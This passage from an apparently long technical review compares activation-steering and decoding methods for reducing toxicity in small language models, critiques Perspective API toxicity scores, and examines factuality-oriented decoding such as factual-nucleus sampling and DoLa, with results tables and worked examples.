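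| No steering | 0.591 / 4.1 | 0.912 / 7.7 | 0.589 / 7.6 |
| SASA | 0.579 / 4.2 | 0.448 / 13.6 | 0.558 / 6.9 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 0.134 / 7.2 | 0.366 / 12.2 | 0.481 / 7.1 |
| TIDE | 0.156 / 5.5 | 0.324 / 14.0 | 0.233 / 7.9 |

SASA had almost no effect at the low temperature. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that the model's probabilities are then too concentrated for the margins to shift them. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7 times as likely at a temperature of 1, but nearly 500 million times as likely at 0.1. SASA did work on GPT-2 Large at a temperature of 1, though reward-augmented decoding produced less toxic and more fluent text there. On Qwen3-4B, SASA lowered toxicity only slightly. The rerun used Ko and colleagues' own code, so a faulty copy of the method is unlikely to explain the weak results.

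TIDE revises text until Perspective API scores it below 0.5, and the test uses the same score, so a toxicity probability near zero is almost guaranteed. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore scored the texts again with Detoxify. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE's lead over reward-augmented decoding at a similar perplexity shrank, with scores of 0.114 and 0.121. On Qwen3-4B, the lead remained large, at 0.091 against 0.237.

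TIDE works "without training", but it still depends on labelled data because it sends every draft to Perspective API, a classifier trained on human ratings. A local classifier could replace Perspective API and keep the text private, but that would again mean running a second model.

Generating the drafts also takes time. Each round produces nine continuations, and GPT-2 Large needed 3.2 rounds on average, or about 29 continuations for every one that the user sees. On the three small models, TIDE took between 2.9 and 4.5 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 for reward-augmented decoding. With 29 drafts and a scorer available, one could also pick the least toxic draft, but none of the methods in the comparison does this. It would help little at a temperature of 0.1, where the drafts would be nearly identical, but at a temperature of 1 it would be a strong alternative.

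### Steering activations only where necessary

Ordinary activation steering adds the same direction v to the activations h at every token, whether or not the text is about to turn toxic. Pushing harmless text in that direction brings no benefit and can damage fluency or knowledge. Conditional steering addresses this with a factor s(h) between 0 and 1 that depends on the current text:

h ← h + α · s(h) · v

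The CAST method sets s to 1 if the activations point far enough in a chosen direction, and to 0 otherwise. DSAS trains a small classifier on the activations and uses its output as s, so the steering gets stronger as the signs of toxicity increase.

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a second restriction. Even when the text is toxic, most of the numbers in h may have nothing to do with toxicity, and others may already have a harmless value. GAPS therefore applies two tests to each number separately. The first, done once in advance, measures how often the number is higher in a random toxic example than in a random non-toxic one. A result near 50 percent means that the number carries no information about toxicity, so GAPS never changes it. With the paper's 5,000 examples of each kind, the excluded range is roughly 46 to 54 percent.

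GAPS applies the second test at every token. It models a number's values in toxic text as one bell curve and its values in non-toxic text as another, and changes the number only if its current value fits the toxic curve better. If a number averages 1 in toxic text and 0 in non-toxic text, with the same spread in both, GAPS changes it at 0.8 but not at 0.3.

Fereidouni and colleagues took 500 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, sampled ten continuations of each and counted how many a classifier labelled toxic. To check for side effects, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, which shows how well the steered model still predicts ordinary text, and the average probability the model gives to the right answer on MMLU, a stricter measure than the usual share of correct answers. For each method they tried a range of strengths and reported the one with the lowest toxicity among those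 that raised perplexity by at most 5 percent and lowered the MMLU score by at most 3 percent.

| Model | Method | Toxic continuations | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | No steering | 6.52% | 0.586 | 16.06 |
| Gemma-3 4B | CAST | 3.70% | 0.570 | 15.88 |
| Gemma-3 4B | CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 0.569 | 15.70 |
| Gemma-3 4B | DSAS | 3.52% | 0.573 | 15.76 |
| Gemma-3 4B | DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 0.569 | 16.54 |
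| Qwen-3 1.7B | No steering | 6.42% | 0.539 | 13.43 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | CAST | 3.56% | 0.550 | 14.00 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | CAST with GAPS | 2.12% | 0.546 | 14.02 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | DSAS | 4.06% | 0.545 | 13.80 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | DSAS with GAPS | 2.32% | 0.538 | 14.07 |

For a given loss of ability, GAPS removed more toxicity than either conditional method alone. Most of the improvement came from the test at every token. With that test alone, DSAS reached 1.26 percent on Gemma and 1.86 percent on Qwen, and the Qwen result was better than with both tests together. Steering at a different layer gave similar results. The two tests add only a few operations per number and don't require an extra run of the model.

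These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Fereidouni and colleagues picked the best strength for each method from the same results they report. They also used Gemma with DSAS, the combination that produced the lowest toxicity, to choose the cut-off for the first test. That choice mattered little, since the other cut-offs they tried gave toxicity between 0.40 and 0.70 percent. GAPS also needs labelled data, in this case 10,000 prompts that Perspective API had already scored, but it needs no external classifier while the model writes.

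A broader objection to activation steering is that it isn't reliable from one text to the next. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, cite earlier evidence that many traits don't respond to steering. Even for those that do, a substantial share of examples moves in the wrong direction. This may not show in the average. If steering lowers the toxicity score by 0.2 in 65 of 100 texts and raises it by 0.1 in the other 35, the average still falls by almost 0.1.

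Conditional steering partly answers the objection. It leaves most harmless text alone, so steering has fewer chances to make it worse, and GAPS also avoids pushing numbers that are already in the harmless range. But both methods only detect that a text looks toxic, without checking that the push will make that particular text less toxic.

The results do limit how often steering could have turned a text toxic. With DSAS and GAPS, 24 of 5,000 continuations (0.48 percent) were classified as toxic. Even if steering caused all 24, it turned fewer than one text in 200 toxic. For Qwen, the same reasoning gives a limit of about one in 50. These counts do not include increases in toxicity that stay below the classifier's threshold. All 500 prompts were toxic, so the test does not show whether steering makes continuations of harmless prompts worse.

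### Are small models easier to steer?

Three studies compared models of different sizes from the same family, with conflicting results. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that steering had less effect on larger models. Deshpande and colleagues also had more success with the smaller of two models. But *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that more concepts are steerable in larger models.

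| Study | Models | What they steered | What they measured | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2 chat models, 7, 13 and 70 billion | Refusal of harmful requests | Change in how often the model picks the refusal from two answers | Weaker in larger models |
| Deshpande and colleagues | OLMo-2, 7 and 32 billion | Toxicity, hallucination, unfaithfulness to a source and flattery, all upwards | Ratings of 256-token answers for the trait, coherence and variety | Better results with the smaller model |
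| Billa | Pythia, 160 million to 6.9 billion | 23 simple concepts, such as which continent a place is on | Change in the probability of one target word | 5 steerable concepts in the smallest model, 9 in the largest |

Ali and colleagues summarised their result in a formula, where x is the number of parameters in billions and y the largest effect of steering:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

The formula gives 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion one and 0.08 for the 70-billion one. Nearly all of the decline is between the first two models. A curve with three adjustable numbers can fit three points almost perfectly, so the close fit isn't evidence of a general law. The formula also gives impossible values for small models, such as 1.66 at one billion parameters, when a probability can't change by more than 1. Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models have more layers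 after the intervention, which dilute its effect. The added direction may also have been small compared with the larger models' activations, in which case a larger one might have worked.

Billa's study is the only one of the three that includes models under 4 billion parameters, but its concepts are unlike toxicity, because each is a fact or category that a model can express by completing a prompt with a single word. Billa applied each model's output layer to its intermediate activations to check whether the right word was already the top prediction there. This check predicted well which concepts steering could change. Steering can't bring out a concept the model hasn't learned, and larger models have learned more concepts, which would explain why the number of steerable concepts rose with size. That number levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The effects were small throughout,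 with an average change in probability of 0.011 in the smallest model and 0.037 in the largest.

Steering broad traits such as refusal may not require a large model. Billa found that in a tuned one-billion-parameter Llama model, a single direction in the middle layer separated refusals from other answers almost perfectly. For factual concepts in Google's Gemma-2-2B, steering had no effect at the middle layer and worked only near the end of the model. If toxicity behaves more like refusal than a fact, a small model may already represent it well enough for steering to work.

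Deshpande and colleagues did include toxicity, but they steered towards it to get toxic examples for training safety classifiers. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged how toxic the answers were. A model that is easy to make toxic may be harder to make polite. Ali and colleagues saw such a difference in all three Llama models, where steering away from refusal had a much larger effect than steering towards it. They suggest that safety training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum. By the same logic, a tuned model that is rarely toxic has more room to become toxic than to improve.

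None of these studies therefore supports the claim that models of up to 4 billion parameters are easier to steer away from toxicity. Han and colleagues' results come closest to a direct test, and they show no trend across the three GPT-2 sizes. GAPS reduced toxicity more in Gemma-3 4B than in Qwen-3 1.7B, but the two models differ in training as well as in size. A proper test would be to steer several sizes of model from one family away from toxicity and compare them at strengths that reduce each model's fluency by the same amount.

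### Making toxicity easier to remove

Training data may matter more than model size for how well steering works. Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, which has about one billion parameters, from scratch on several mixtures of text. Every mixture had the same roughly 20 billion tokens from C4, a filtered web corpus. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules, at shares from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 points. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

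Li and colleagues then steered the models with inference-time intervention, a form of activation steering first developed to make answers more truthful. It changes only selected attention heads, the parts of each layer that pass information between tokens. They steered 30 heads at three strengths. The table gives Perspective API toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the model trained without 4chan posts and the one trained with 10 percent. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity on ordinary web text, so a rise from 2.60 to 3.23 means perplexity almost doubles.

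| Steering | No 4chan: ToxiGen | No 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | No 4chan: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained partly on 4chan posts was more toxic than the model trained on clean text without steering, but less toxic at every steering strength. Its toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan posts in the training text increased to 10 percent. Beyond that share, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the clean model.

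Li and colleagues attribute the result to how a model stores what it learns. A model has to represent more features of text than it has separate directions in its activations, so some features share directions. If it has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with that of a more common feature, such as talk about religion or illness. Suppose the overlap is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pushing toxicity down by 5 units also moves the other feature by 4 units, which makes the text worse. With an overlap of 0.3, the other feature moves by only 1.5 units, so toxicity can be pushed down further before the text gets as bad.

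They observed this in a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions. As they added data for a rare feature, its overlap with the others fell sharply. In Olmo-1B they couldn't measure the overlap directly, so they trained simple classifiers on the activations of each attention head. The classifiers recognised toxic text slightly better in the model trained on 25 percent 4chan posts than in the one trained on clean data, and more heads reached the high accuracy that this kind of steering looks for when choosing which heads to use.

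Comparing the models at equal steering strength favors the 4chan model, because it also loses more fluency at that strength. A fairer comparison matches them on loss, pairing the clean model under strong steering (2.88) with the 4chan model under medium steering (2.85). The 4chan model is then far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Li and colleagues trained their classifiers on ToxiGen texts. If the steering directions came from the same texts, that could be why the 4chan model does so much better on that test.

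Li and colleagues also trained the models further with DPO, which doesn't involve steering, and the results provide stronger support. The clean model then scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the model trained with 10 percent 4chan posts scored 13.0, with almost the same loss (2.71 and 2.73). Further training on example answers produced a much smaller difference (28.0 and 25.8).

Only developers who train a model from scratch can use this approach, because it requires adding 4chan posts to the training data. The best share of toxic text may differ for models trained on more than 20 billion tokens, and Li and colleagues advise developers to determine it by experiment. The approach carries a particular risk for small models that people download and run themselves, because they can leave out the steering. Without it, the model is more toxic than one trained on clean text, scoring 46 rather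 than 31 on RealToxicityPrompts.

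## Do lower toxicity scores mean less harmful text?

Lower toxicity scores usually mean fewer swearwords and open insults, but they are weak evidence of a drop in hate that is coded or politely worded. Most of the scores come from Perspective API, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit retrained without version numbers and will switch off on 31 December 2026. Large reductions measured within one experiment are still credible, but small differences between methods are much less certain, especially when the scores come from different papers.

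### What a Perspective score measures

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training text. The service was free, took about a tenth of a second per request and covered 18 languages. Once it was used in RealToxicityPrompts, researchers who wanted to compare their results with earlier ones had to use it too.

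Its scores are hard to interpret because Jigsaw adjusted them to a collection in which half the texts were toxic, and toxic text is much rarer in most real collections. Suppose that in an even mix, 80 percent of texts scoring 0.8 are toxic, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only 4 percent of all texts are toxic, the odds fall to 4 × 0.04/0.96, or about 0.17, and only 14 percent of texts with that score are toxic. The usual cut-off of 0.5 is therefore a convention and doesn't mark the point where most readers would object.

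The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. This doesn't affect the usual 20-token continuations, but Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested LTLA on 1,000-token texts, which run to several thousand characters. Unless they scored those texts in pieces, the reported reduction in toxicity applies only to the openings.

### Why GPT-2 Large has two scores

The DExperts and TRACE papers give very different toxicity scores for the same unsteered model, GPT-2 Large. The difference could come from the prompts, the sampling or the classifier.

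| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | Liu and colleagues (2021) | Weng and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from RealToxicityPrompts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Continuations per prompt | 25 | 25 |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.527 | 0.385 |
| Toxicity probability | 0.520 | 0.254 |
| Perplexity | 25.45 | 25.57 |
| Diversity (three-token sequences) | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The prompts are unlikely to have caused the gap of 0.142, because Weng and colleagues state that they followed the earlier setup. Even if they drew a different random sample of prompts, chance could not explain a gap that large. Different sampling settings are also an unlikely cause, because a lower temperature or a smaller set of candidate tokens would have made the text more predictable, and the two perplexities differ by only half a percent.

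The remaining possible cause is the classifier, and there is direct evidence that it changed. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old texts with Perspective API in early 2023. The average score of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts had fallen from 0.29 to 0.19 since 2020, and the number classed as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Model outputs also scored lower. The expected maximum toxicity of text from UDDIA, a method that reduces bias and toxicity during generation, fell from 0.332 to 0.236 within months of publication. This 29 percent drop is close to the 27 percent difference between the two scores for GPT-2 Large.

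Niu and colleagues' score of 0.499 for unsteered GPT-2 Large doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because they published their DetoxiGen paper in January 2024, almost a year after the rescoring. They may have scored their text earlier or used harder prompts. A changed classifier is still the best explanation for the gap between 0.527 and 0.385, but only rescoring the 2021 text alongside the 2025 text would settle it.

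Many of the changes were corrections. Perspective API gave a sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, a score of 0.87 in 2020 and 0.01 in 2023. Some of the text that researchers reported as toxic in 2020 and 2021 was therefore not toxic. The newer version reclassified another 232 prompts from non-toxic to toxic, and those with the largest increases mostly contained compound swearwords that the older version had missed.

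### Which comparisons remain valid

A comparison of toxicity scores is sound when the same researchers generate text with and without steering from the same prompts, and score all of it at about the same time. They can also rescore older text together with their own, as Deng and Raffel did for reward-augmented decoding. Pozzobon and colleagues advise treating scores as out of date if the scored text was never released.

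Copied scores can greatly exaggerate progress. In the TRACE paper, TRACE scores 0.163 and DExperts 0.314, a lead of 0.151. If rescoring lowered the DExperts score by the same proportion as it lowered the score of unsteered GPT-2 Large, DExperts would score about 0.23, and the lead would shrink by more than half. This correction is rough, because rescoring did not lower every method's score by the same proportion. UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods afterward, and further training on non-toxic web text looked better.

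Even a regularly updated ranking can mix old and new scores. HELM, a public benchmark that compared 37 language models, added models at different times and kept their original toxicity scores. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the text in April 2023, when the benchmark was less than six months old. The share of outputs scored as toxic changed for 13 models, which altered the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its text was the same.

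### What happens when the service closes

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure of Perspective API to lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with migration. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the shutdown makes benchmarks based on the API impossible to reproduce, because nobody will be able to recompute or verify their scores.

To preserve part of the record, they released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They recommend using the archive only for comparisons with past results. For new evaluations, they recommend human ratings where possible, or open classifiers that researchers can download and identify by version. They also ask Jigsaw to publish its model versions and the instructions it gave to human raters.

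Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for a long-term replacement. These include that its developers should keep every version available, state exactly what it measures, test each language separately and make the score reflect how much people agree. It should also be independent of the systems it evaluates and not rely on one organisation for funding. They conclude that no existing classifier has both fixed versions and a clear statement of what it measures.

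The archive cannot score text from steering methods invented after the closure. To compare a new method with DExperts, researchers will have to run both sets of text through another classifier, which is possible because Liu and colleagues released the DExperts continuations. If a method's text was never released, someone will have to repeat the original experiment.

### Steering and grading with related classifiers

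When researchers use the same classifier to steer a model and to grade the result, the score doesn't show the classifier's mistakes. Suppose 100 unsteered texts include 20 hateful ones, of which 15 contain slurs and 5 are politely worded. The classifier flags the 15 with slurs, misses the 5 polite ones and wrongly flags 5 harmless texts in a minority dialect, so measured toxicity is 20 percent. Steering with that classifier replaces every flagged text with one that passes, and measured toxicity falls to zero. Even if all the replacements are harmless, the 5 polite hateful texts remain, and the 5 harmless dialect texts have been replaced.

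The overlap is most direct in TIDE, TRACE and LTLA, which depend on Perspective API's scores for both steering and grading. Hartmann and colleagues also count DExperts among the methods trained on such scores, but Liu and colleagues trained its guides on comments rated by people. Those comments came from a Jigsaw competition, and the ratings in such collections usually follow the scheme behind Perspective API's own training data. The guides and Perspective API may therefore apply the same criteria for toxicity.

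Switching to another classifier doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was the second check in the TIDE experiments. It was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's intent. If Detoxify and Perspective API agree, it is less likely that a method exploits a quirk of one classifier, but the two could still share errors learned from similar data.

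### Missed hate and false alarms

Classifiers miss hateful text that avoids familiar words. *Toxic Bias* (2023), which examines Perspective API's treatment of German, cites evidence that rewriting messages to use well-known antisemitic codes can lower their toxicity scores substantially. In one test that Hartmann and colleagues describe, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

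In another study, researchers compared Perspective API's scores with human judgements of incivility in congressional tweets. At the best threshold, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.33. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that are flagged, so a classifier that achieved one third on both would get this score. The score is low partly because incivility and toxicity are different concepts.

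Perspective API's false positives disproportionately affect minorities. In early tests, its developer, Jigsaw, found that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. Later studies found that the service too often flagged African-American English, slurs that minorities had reclaimed and content by or about LGBTQ people. Some of these errors may have become rarer, since prompts that the service no longer rated toxic in 2023 often contained words such as "black", "white" and "sex".

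Steering can pass these errors on to the model. If a guide treats a dialect as a sign of toxicity, it lowers the probability of that dialect's words even in friendly conversation. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that detoxified models became less useful for African-American English and for text that mentions minority groups, and traced the damage to misleading associations in the toxicity data.

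In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) reported a similar drawback for text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. They also asked people to rate the output. After strong detoxification, the raters often disagreed with the classifier's remaining high scores, so many of the texts still flagged were probably false alarms. Steering harder to remove them would bring little benefit and could suppress more harmless text.

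Hartmann and colleagues add that filtering training data with such a classifier removes minority dialects before a model can learn them. Later work has documented the classifiers' biases more thoroughly than the effects of steering on dialects. None of the small-model experiments described earlier reported text quality separately for African-American English. The perplexity test used for GAPS would not detect a loss of quality in that dialect because it covers only Wikipedia sentences.

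### DExperts and implicit hate

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, May 2026) replicated DExperts and tested whether it also works on hate without slurs. The study used GPT-2 Small with the original small guides, which reweight its token probabilities. The researchers reduced the steering strength from 2 to 1.5 to make the text more natural, sampled one continuation per prompt and counted how many scored below 0.5 on Perspective API.

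| Prompts | Steering | Maximum length | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | None | 20 tokens | 95.8% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | DExperts | 20 tokens | 100% |
| ToxiGen | None | Not tested | Not tested |
| ToxiGen | DExperts | 30 tokens | 98.5% |

The improvement from 95.8 to 100 percent agrees with the original study, but it looks more complete than the original result because each prompt had only one continuation. In 2021, with the same small guides and GPT-2 Large, 11.8 percent of prompts produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts. If all prompts were equally risky, about one continuation in 200 would be toxic. A modest sample with one continuation per prompt could easily include none of these. Surana and colleagues also list a repetition penalty for the steered runs but not for the unsteered one, so steering may not account for the whole difference.

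Without more information, the drop to 98.5 percent is too small to support their interpretation that DExperts is brittle against implicit hate. They don't report the number of prompts. With 200 prompts per set, the drop would mean three toxic texts in the ToxiGen set and none in the other, and chance alone would put all three in the ToxiGen set about one time in eight. With 2,000 per set, it would be 30 against none, which chance could hardly explain. Even then, the ToxiGen texts could be up to 50 percent longer, which gave the model more opportunity to write something toxic.

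The lack of an unsteered run on ToxiGen matters more, because we can't tell from the replication whether DExperts reduced toxicity there. DExperts removed 85 percent of the toxic texts if GPT-2 Small alone would have scored 90 percent, but had no effect if it would have scored 98.5 percent.

The result is even harder to interpret because Perspective API is known to miss implicit hate, so the 98.5 percent may include hateful texts it did not flag. Surana and colleagues found stereotypes presented as facts and insults disguised as compliments among the texts it did flag. People would have to read a random sample of the texts that passed, from both the steered and the unsteered model, to estimate how many hateful texts it missed.

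### Which improvements hold up

The toxicity reduction from DExperts on GPT-2 Large is among the better supported. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the old continuations, most methods kept nearly the same ranking, so the benefit does not depend on the 2021 version of Perspective API. Liu and colleagues also collected 960 human comparisons between DExperts and four alternatives, with three people judging each one. They judged DExperts less toxic more often than each alternative, though its lead over unsteered GPT-2 was modest.

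Some evidence that TRACE reduces toxicity comes from a judge other than Perspective API. GPT-4o mini rated the non-toxicity of Gemma 2B's text at 4.39 out of 5 without steering, 4.69 with TRACE and 4.65 after DPO training. The difference between TRACE and DPO is too small to rank the two.

The evidence for other methods is thinner. The student ratings of LM-Steer were too few to confirm its lower automatic scores. Detoxify also showed a large lead for TIDE on Qwen3-4B, which is some evidence despite the related training data, but human raters have yet to confirm it. For implicit hate, no experiment described here compares human ratings of a small model's text with and without steering.

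## Can decoding make a small model more factual?

Decoding can make a small model somewhat more factual, mainly by reducing random choices when the model already ranks the true answer first. The evidence is weaker for methods meant to correct the ranking. The best known of these, DoLa, made GPT-2 Medium do worse than guessing on a test of factuality, and the main results for three newer methods come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Restricting a model's answers to names from a list raised scores at every size from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, but part of that gain comes from better-matched wording and hints in the list.

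### How sampling adds errors

A model can rank the true continuation first and still write a false one, because sampling sometimes picks a less likely token. Suppose a model has written "The Golden Gate Bridge opened to traffic in". It assigns a probability of 44 percent to 1937, the correct year, 26 percent to 1936, 18 percent to 1933 and 12 percent to 1940. Greedy decoding always picks 1937. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps all four years and is wrong 56 percent of the time. Only one year is correct here, whereas several words would be acceptable at most places in a sentence.

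*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) measured factual errors in five models trained on the same text. The models continued about 16,000 prompts, some true and some false. The main measure, entity error, is the share of names, dates and similar items in the continuations that don't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. One of the researchers also judged the factuality of 200 continuations by hand, and those judgements had a correlation of −0.77 with entity error. The correlation weakened to −0.46 when two paid annotators joined and the majority decided, so entity error is only a rough guide to what ordinary readers would find.

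The results after true prompts are below, in percent. Sampling means nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, and the last two columns show how often continuations ended in repeated phrases.

| Parameters | Entity error, sampling | Entity error, greedy | Repetition, sampling | Repetition, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7 | 48.6 | 0.6 | 59.1 |
| 357 million | 56.7 | 43.0 | 0.6 | 45.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4 | 39.9 | 0.2 | 33.1 |
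| 8.3 billion | 40.6 | 28.1 | 0.1 | 19.4 |
| 530 billion | 33.3 | 20.9 | 0.1 | 15.9 |

Greedy decoding lowered entity error by 12 to 15 percentage points at every size. With it, the 1.3-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 8.3-billion one did with sampling. But greedy decoding helped the larger model just as much, so it didn't close the gap between them.

Greedy decoding also makes small models repeat themselves. Even the largest model, when asked to continue a sentence about lung cancer, wrote the same American Cancer Society statistic over and over. This repetition may make greedy decoding look more factual than it is, because repetitive text contains fewer different names to get wrong.

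### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee and colleagues looked for a compromise between the two. They reasoned that randomness does little harm at the start of a sentence, when almost any subject is possible, and more harm later, when few words would make the sentence true. "Samuel Witwer's father is" contains no error yet, but the model's continuation, "a Lutheran minister", was invented. Factual-nucleus sampling therefore shrinks the set of candidate tokens as each sentence goes on:

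pₜ = max(ω, p · λᵗ⁻¹)

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, p the starting threshold, λ the rate of decay and ω a lower limit. The threshold returns to p after every full stop.

With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.39 for the ninth, and it reaches the lower limit at the twelfth. If every word is one token, the year in the Golden Gate sentence is the ninth, where 1937 alone exceeds the threshold, so the model always writes it. In the shorter sentence "The bridge opened in", the year would be the fifth token, and the model could still write 1936. The method narrows the choice according to a token's position, without identifying which words are facts. It also never changes the ranking of the tokens, so if the model ranked 1936 first, the narrower choice would make it wrong every time.

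The 1.3-billion-parameter model had these results after true prompts. Diversity here refers to four-token sequences, and Wikipedia articles score about 0.77.

| Decoding | Entity error | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, λ = 0.9, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, λ = 0.9, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
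| Factual-nucleus, λ = 0.5, ω = 0.2 | 39.3% | 0.38 | 16.1% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

The method needs neither a second model nor any training. Its mildest setting achieved about half of greedy decoding's improvement and kept the text as varied as Wikipedia. Its strictest setting matched greedy decoding's error rate with half the repetition. Lowering p for the whole text produced more errors at the same diversity.

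The largest improvement required further training. Lee and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, put the article's title before every sentence and counted only prediction errors in the second half of each sentence. With factual-nucleus sampling, the model's entity error fell to 23.6 percent, below the 33.3 percent of a 530-billion-parameter model with ordinary sampling and no further training. But the small model's text was much more repetitive, and the test also used Wikipedia to judge accuracy. The same training and sampling lowered the large model's error to 14.5 percent.

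### Subtracting a weaker prediction

Contrastive decoding tries to change the ranking. It runs a large model and a smaller one from the same family and favours the tokens that the large model rates much more highly. The idea is that both models have learned common phrases, so whatever only the large one predicts is more likely to be knowledge. The score of a token x is

score(x) = log p_large(x) − log p_small(x), if p_large(x) ≥ α · max p_large

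and any token below that cut-off gets a probability of zero. Researchers proposed the method in 2022 to make text more fluent and coherent, not more factual. It needs a second, weaker model, which is awkward for a small model, since its weaker partner would have to be smaller still.

DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, takes the weaker prediction from inside the model. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, apply the model's output layer to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. This gives a second set of probabilities, q_early, to subtract from the final ones:

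score(x) = log q_final(x) − log q_early(x)

with the same cut-off at α = 0.1. Suppose the model has to name the capital of Washington State:

| Next token | Final layer | Early layer | Final ÷ early | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Spokane | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.10 |
| purple | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0 |

(The early layer gives its remaining probability to other words.) "Seattle" is already plausible in the early layer, while "Olympia", the right answer, becomes likely only in the later layers, so the contrast ranks it first. Without the cut-off, which is 0.05 here, "purple" would rank first by a wide margin because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large. The cut-off also keeps easy words from being replaced. If the final layer gives "the" a probability of 0.95, no other token can reach a tenth of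 that, so "the" is chosen whatever its ratio.

At each step, DoLa picks the early layer whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's. Chuang and colleagues observed that in LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, predictions for words such as "was" and "the" stopped changing by the middle layers, while predictions for names and dates kept changing until near the end. For each type of task, they use a validation set to select the group of layers DoLa can choose from. DoLa needs no second model and slowed generation by 1 to 8 percent.

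Inference-time intervention is a form of activation steering that adds a direction v, scaled by α, to the activations h of selected attention heads. An earlier experiment used it against toxicity. For truthfulness, v comes from labelled true and false answers, so the method needs labels but no second model.

Chuang and colleagues compared the three methods on LLaMA models. A trained version of GPT-3 judged the TruthfulQA answers, and all figures in the table are percentages.

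| Model | Method | TruthfulQA, true and informative | TruthfulQA, declined | FACTOR-News | FACTOR-Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 26.9 | 2.9 | 58.3 | 58.6 |
| LLaMA-7B | Inference-time intervention | 43.5 | – | – | – |
| LLaMA-7B | DoLa | 40.8 | 0.6 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | None | 31.7 | 38.1 | 63.8 | 69.5 |
| LLaMA-33B | Contrastive decoding | 36.7 | 62.7 | 63.3 | 71.3 |
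| LLaMA-33B | DoLa | 49.1 | 8.2 | 65.4 | 70.3 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, DoLa scored close to inference-time intervention, which uses a direction derived from TruthfulQA's own labelled answers. Contrastive decoding, with LLaMA-7B as the weaker model, made the 33-billion-parameter model decline to answer almost two thirds of the questions. DoLa made that model decline less often, which accounts for the improvement in the table. The share of informative answers rose from 69.0 to 92.4 percent, while the share of true answers fell from 62.5 to 56.4 percent. On FACTOR, where the model only has to rank the true continuation first, DoLa raised scores by about 1 to 4 percentage points.

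### DoLa on smaller and newer models

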